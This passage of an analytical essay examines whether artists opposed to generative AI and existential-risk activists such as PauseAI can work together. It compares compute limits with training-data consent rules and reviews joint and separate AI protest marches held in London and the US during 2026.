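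Artists could also help existential-risk activists get the public support they need. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) found that campaigns centred on extinction had not produced sustained mobilisation. People avoid thinking about death, underestimate how fast exponential growth can be, and often can't connect extinction with their own lives. Job losses and damage to relationships or mental health raise concern more easily. An illustrator who has lost commissions can describe such a harm from experience, which fits PauseAI's advice to spokespeople to begin with what listeners already see. But artists may well feel used if a speech opens with their lost work and then makes a demand that would do nothing about it.

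### A compute limit and a consent rule compared

Stable Diffusion, the generator in Ortiz's lawsuit, is a useful test of how far the two sides' demands overlap. Its developers reported using about 150,000 hours on A100 chips to train the first version. An A100 can perform at most about 3.12 × 10¹⁴ operations per second in the number format commonly used for training. Assuming that the chips ran at 30% of that speed, a typical figure, the training compute was:

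150,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 3.12 × 10¹⁴ × 0.3 ≈ 5 × 10²² operations

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, about 2,000 times as many as Stable Diffusion's training used. Even if the chips had run at full speed throughout that training, the law's threshold would be almost 600 times the total. The limit that PauseAI proposed in 2024, 10²⁵ operations, is about 200 times what Stable Diffusion used. A company could train an image generator with 100 times as much compute as Stable Diffusion and stay below both limits, so a pause on frontier AI alone would leave image generators, the artists' main target, on the market.

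A consent rule would cover Stable Diffusion whatever its size, but it would not stop a superintelligence trained on licensed data, and might not delay one by much. Newton-Rex puts the upper end of spending on a model at a billion dollars. If licences cost another billion, the total would double. Small companies might have to give up, but the richest ones, which activists fear most, could probably pay. Developers can also train models, without any novelist's permission, on mathematics and programming problems whose answers a computer can check.

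The overlap would be larger if the rule applied to existing models. The plaintiffs in *Andersen* want infringing copies destroyed, and companies trained their frontier models on scraped work too. If courts ordered those companies to destroy the models and retrain on licensed data, they could lose months, which existential-risk activists would probably welcome. But courts may well award money instead.

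### Measures that could serve both

Both sides could support a law requiring companies to disclose their training data. Ortiz found her paintings in LAION because the dataset was public, but artists usually can't check a company's private collection. Safety researchers could use the same records to see whether a model was trained on dangerous material, such as instructions for making viruses, or on the tests they use to evaluate it. Disclosure would help artists more, because it would give them evidence for lawsuits and licence negotiations but wouldn't slow frontier AI.

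Liability is a harder cause for the two movements to share. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, argued on its podcast in May 2026 for AI tools under human control instead of systems that replace people, with legal liability as one of the safeguards. Many artists would like that aim. However, a law that makes developers pay for deaths or cyberattacks would not compensate an illustrator who lost work to a lawful competitor, and no one could collect damages after extinction. To serve both movements, a liability law would also have to cover unauthorised training and make insurers and investors cautious before a disaster happened.

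A general slowdown is closest to what existential-risk activists want, and artists who make the labour argument also have reason to want one. Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, which calls for a prohibition, lists both extinction and "human economic obsolescence" among its concerns. A superintelligence could presumably take most of the creative work that today's generators still do badly. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported in July on a proposal by the AI Futures Project, a research non-profit, to delay superintelligence until 2040. The delay would give artists time to win their lawsuits and negotiate contracts, but the generators already on sale would keep competing with them in the meantime unless the slowdown also covered small models.

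## What happened when they signed and marched together

In October 2025, well-known artists and existential-risk activists signed the Future of Life Institute's Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly agree that developers will do it safely and controllably, and there is "strong public buy-in". *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists some of the hundreds of first signatories, including Hinton and Bengio, the political commentator Steve Bannon, Prince Harry, the actors Stephen Fry and Joseph Gordon-Levitt, and the musician will.i.am. Hardin does not name Ortiz, Newton-Rex or Southen, but they may have signed, since the list covers only a small share of the signatories.

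Fry and Gordon-Levitt gave different reasons for signing. Fry said that superintelligence would be "a power that we could neither understand nor control", which is the activists' argument. Gordon-Levitt wants AI tools that help cure diseases, but asked whether AI also needs to "imitate humans, groom our kids, turn us all into slop junkies" (slop is low-quality AI-generated material) and make fortunes from advertising. He thinks this is what big technology companies mean by superintelligence. But companies can do everything he objects to with systems much weaker than those the statement covers, so the prohibition he signed would leave most of it legal.

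The condition about public support fits his reasons better. It lets people refuse for any reason, so a public that feared for its jobs or culture could keep the prohibition in place even after scientists agreed that the technology was safe.

In March 2026 SAG-AFTRA, the union that represents American screen actors and broadcasters, endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), a statement about keeping humans in charge of AI. So did PauseAI, ControlAI and the Future of Life Institute, along with a teachers' union and several religious and family groups. Of the 42 organisations whose logos appear on the declaration's website, SAG-AFTRA is the only one that mainly represents artists. A union answers to its members, so its signature probably carries more weight than an individual film star's. But endorsing shared principles commits a union to much less than campaigning for them would, and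 actors can want humans in charge of AI without expecting it to kill anyone.

### The London march

On 28 February 2026 PauseAI UK held its first march with groups that oppose AI companies for other reasons. Its main partner was Pull the Plug, which Frieda Lurken and Harry Atkinson had set up in late 2025. Lurken had helped found the climate group Extinction Rebellion, and Atkinson had been a film story editor. Pull the Plug's *About Us* describes the group as neither against technology nor "anti-AI". The group wants the UK government to pay for citizens' assemblies, in which ordinary people hear from experts and make binding decisions about AI.

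The marchers set out from OpenAI's office near King's Cross and stopped outside Meta, Google DeepMind and Google. According to Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*, about 300 people attended at the peak, while Pull the Plug counted 500 over the whole day, including a meeting afterwards. A volunteer's account, Extinction Rebellion UK's *MARCH AGAINST THE MACHINES* (2026), puts the number in the "thousands". That is almost certainly wrong, because PauseAI (2026) claimed only "more than 300" even though it had good reason to want a large figure. The march was still much larger than PauseAI's London protest the previous summer, which attracted a few dozen people.

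PauseAI demanded that the heads of AI companies publicly support a pause, as a first step towards binding international rules. Pull the Plug demanded its assemblies. MLex's *Back stronger AI safeguards and 'democratic control,' campaigners urge UK govt* (2026) summarises a joint statement to the government that called for both binding assemblies and a global pause on frontier research. Neither demand was about consent or payment for training data.

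Artists came anyway, including three picture-book authors and illustrators who attended together. One of them had spent six hours making a flag that read "AI is the thief of everything." She told Transformer that AI "is just scraping our work and regurgitating it and replacing us", which combines the consent and labour arguments. The group also worried about the "crushing of creativity" and what it would do to people in general. A musician called Andy didn't want an outright ban and suggested a licensing scheme that would authorise only legitimate uses of AI. His scheme would control what people do with AI, whereas the licences that artists' campaigns usually ask for would control what companies train it on. Transformer doesn't quote any of these artists on extinction.

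The Extinction Rebellion volunteer described herself as a mother and "a creative worker who relies on technology for my job". She wrote that the placards weren't against technology: "We were asking for a pause." So at least one creative worker had adopted PauseAI's demand, although she was also there to handle media for another campaign.

The speeches covered many subjects. Fournes, PauseAI's chief executive, named art and human dignity among the marchers' concerns and told them they had "all arrived at the same conclusion: slow down." PauseAI's organising director, Irina Tavera, spoke about autonomous weapons and compared AI with the arrival of nuclear weapons. Rachael Kent, a lecturer who had won a class action against Apple over its App Store prices, talked about corporate power and hardly mentioned AI. Outside Meta, the host asked the crowd whether it trusted technology companies to protect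 people's jobs, data and children, and the crowd shouted "no" each time. Many marchers talked to Transformer's reporter about creative work, but the reporter describes no speech by an artist.

### Complaints about the message

One marcher believes that superintelligence would kill everyone but is otherwise optimistic about AI. They later published a mixed account of the march, which was their first protest. They enjoyed walking with people who wanted to prevent extinction and liked Fournes's speech, but felt that complaints about monopolies, nuclear-powered data centres and technology billionaires had overshadowed the risk of extinction. They joined in when the crowd chanted "Pause AI" but stayed silent for "Stop the slop", because slop wasn't what worried them, though many artists would probably have done the opposite.

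The march ended with an assembly in a church, where people sat at about a dozen tables and discussed what worried them and what to do about it. At one marcher's table, three people were mainly worried about extinction and three about other things. Extinction came first in the long list that summarised their discussion, but the marcher thought this gave it too little weight. People at another table could agree only that users should be able to hide the AI buttons in apps such as WhatsApp. The marcher would consider going to another PauseAI protest, but probably not one that PauseAI organised with a group the marcher disliked.

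Some people defended the march in their replies. A full-time PauseAI volunteer agreed with much of the description but said the main audience was the public, journalists and politicians, not people who already knew the argument about extinction. The volunteer thought the partnership had increased attendance without weakening the message much. Someone else argued that experienced protesters mostly come from the left, so a march would always sound left-wing. Another marcher, who had started a chant about extinction, said its modest success was the only thing that had made the day worthwhile.

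One commenter estimated from the sign-ups that Pull the Plug had brought roughly three marchers for every one from PauseAI. If so, PauseAI brought only about 75 of the 300, and most of the people who heard its speeches about extinction were there because of another group. A small movement hopes for that kind of audience when it joins an alliance. But speakers from the other groups also got to address PauseAI's supporters, which was what the marcher had complained about.

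Joseph Miller, PauseAI UK's director, had expected such doubts. Before the march he said that most people in AI safety like broad coalitions in theory but have misgivings about working with actual groups that don't emphasise existential risk. He had kept PauseAI's brand, demands and sign-up page separate from Pull the Plug's so that PauseAI's message would stay on future AI. PauseAI invited people to an "AI Safety March", while another sign-up form for the same event was titled *March Against The Machines*. The separation made PauseAI's aims clear to people signing up, but it helped less on the street, where passers-by see a single crowd and hear whoever has the microphone.

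A reader who answered Miller thought the activists' main problem was that most people don't understand the danger. On this view, talking about present harms distracts an audience that already finds it hard to imagine AI more capable than any human. The reader would have felt differently if activists had a politically feasible policy that only needed more supporters. The disagreement matters because an alliance with artists can add supporters fairly quickly but may do little to explain superintelligence. In *One year of PauseAI UK*, the group calls the march a great success for coalition building and mentions coverage in MIT Technology Review, The Independent and The Wall Street Journal.

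Someone who had spent about a year at PauseAI's international organisation was more pessimistic. This person used to think that people who joined for any reason would come to worry about extinction, much as people who become vegan for the environment often come to care about animals. But recruiting people for other reasons turned out to be harder than expected. The organisers of Artists Against Generative AI, a Facebook group with 80,000 members, had at one point agreed to share PauseAI's material, but sharing a post is much easier than getting members to a protest.

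### A march with one demand

Stop the AI Race, a campaign in San Francisco, demands only that the head of every major AI company publicly commit to pausing frontier development if every other major company credibly does the same. Roughly 150 people marched for it in March 2026, according to *Reflections on the largest AI safety protest in US history*, an account by one of the speakers. Most of the marchers seemed to think AI was quite likely to kill everyone, and many people with that view had not attended earlier protests by groups such as PauseAI.

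The organisers had handed out flyers, but almost everyone seemed to be there because they knew someone else who was going. The three illustrators in London had also come as a group. If protests generally grow through friendships, a coalition is useful partly because each group's members have different friends.

The novelist Robin Sloan joined the campaign's next march, on 11 July, from OpenAI's office to Anthropic's headquarters. In *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race*, Sloan (2026) put the crowd in the "low hundreds" and wrote that he would have stayed away from a march about the "diffuse concept of 'AI BAD'". He came because the demand was clear and the companies could conceivably meet it. As evidence that they could, he cited a post in which the Anthropic Institute, part of Anthropic, said it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same.

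Sloan argued for a pause on the grounds that nobody really understands how this technology works, that it has profound effects on the economy and on people's minds, and that businesses and researchers could spend decades absorbing the models that already exist. None of these reasons depends on extinction. He doesn't want to outlaw language models, and his report of the march doesn't mention the use of books to train them. He has been thinking about the technology for ten years, which makes him unusual among artists at protests. An illustrator losing commissions to existing image generators might find his position much less attractive.

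Sloan's experience is better evidence for making clear demands than for talking only about extinction. A march for opt-in consent alone would be just as clear, but many existential-risk activists would probably stay home.

### Later protests

By October, Stop the AI Race had joined a much broader coalition. Irreplaceable, a non-profit founded by climate activists and leaders of civil rights groups and unions, organised a national walkout on the 20th to "Freeze AI". KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now’* (2026) reported rallies across 50 US cities and college campuses, but only about two dozen protesters outside OpenAI's office in San Francisco. Max Blair of Stop the AI Race spoke there, in front of people with signs about water, data centres and the power of big technology companies. In New York State, dozens of students walked out at SUNY Purchase, a college known for its arts programmes. The students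 quoted in News 12's *Students across New York join nationwide ‘AI freeze’ walkout* (2026) were worried about entry-level jobs and about people losing the ability to write.

Neither outlet gives a national total. If a typical site drew two dozen people, about 1,200 took part across 50 sites, but turnout may have varied a great deal.

In *National Walkout to Freeze AI*, Irreplaceable combines the two movements' complaints, warning that the people building AI "say it could kill us all" and are "already stealing our work". However, none of the 22 partners it listed shortly before the walkout was an artists' organisation, although they included a nurses' union, the Women's March and several climate groups. Individual artists may well have walked out.

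*You should come to the AI protest*, an appeal to employees of AI companies, mentions artists among the marchers at another event. It argues that employees can credibly say they understand what the systems can do, while "nurses, artists, and climate advocates" cannot. This is a sensible way to persuade an engineer, but an artist who read it might conclude that the organisers wanted artists there to make the protest bigger and engineers there to give it authority.

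PauseAI and Pull the Plug led separate marches in London, both from the BBC to Downing Street. PauseAI marched on 21 November for a moratorium on advanced AI. Anadolu Ajansı's *İngiltere'de yüzlerce eylemci yapay zekaya yönelik daha sert düzenlemeler istedi* reported hundreds of people, while Mills (2026), in *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI*, reported around 1,000. Pull the Plug marched with Extinction Rebellion on 5 December, and Mills reported hundreds of people at that march.

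The invitation to the December march, Pull The Plug's *Sign Up to March Against The Machines*, mentions "the theft of copyright to create large language models" but not extinction. The sign-up form listed climate, anti-racist, LGBTQ+, trade union and student blocs but none for artists, though volunteers could offer to help with "Art / Craft / Music".

Separate marches don't necessarily mean the groups had quarrelled. Pull The Plug's *Let People Control AI* invited "any and all organisations and individuals" concerned about AI. Some placards in December read "Stop AI before it stops us", a slogan that would have suited PauseAI's march too.

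### Did working together bring more people?

| Date and place (2026) | Organisers | Size | Main demand | Artists' part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 February, London | PauseAI UK, Pull the Plug and others | About 300 at the peak | Company heads to back a pause; binding citizens' assemblies | Illustrators and a musician among the marchers |
| March, San Francisco | Stop the AI Race | Roughly 150 | Each company to pause if all the others do | None reported |
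| 11 July, San Francisco | Stop the AI Race | Low hundreds | Same as in March | Sloan marched |
| 20 October, across the US | Irreplaceable and 22 partners | About two dozen in San Francisco; no national total | A freeze on AI development and new federal rules | No artists' body among the partners |
| 21 November, London | PauseAI | Hundreds, or around 1,000 | A moratorium on advanced AI | None reported |
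| 5 December, London | Pull the Plug and Extinction Rebellion | Hundreds | Regulation and democratic oversight | Invitation mentions copyright |

The broad marches were not clearly larger than the narrow ones. London's joint march was about twice the size of San Francisco's in March, but the July march may have matched it with a single demand. PauseAI held its largest London march without Pull the Plug, but by then Coxon's resignation from Anthropic had drawn much more public attention to extinction, so PauseAI might have attracted an even bigger crowd with a partner. Because the six events took place in different cities and months, comparing them can't separate the effect of an alliance from that of the news.

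The marches are even weaker evidence about artists, because nobody seems to have counted how many came. Most of what is known about their part comes from a few interviews in London and the accounts of two people who wrote about marching. Newton-Rex's statement on AI training has more than 50,000 signatures, and one percent of the signatories would have outnumbered everyone at the London march in February. But most of them live elsewhere, and none of the marches demanded what they had signed for. A march that demanded both a pause and opt-in consent would test the alliance better, because each side would have to turn out for something the other wanted.
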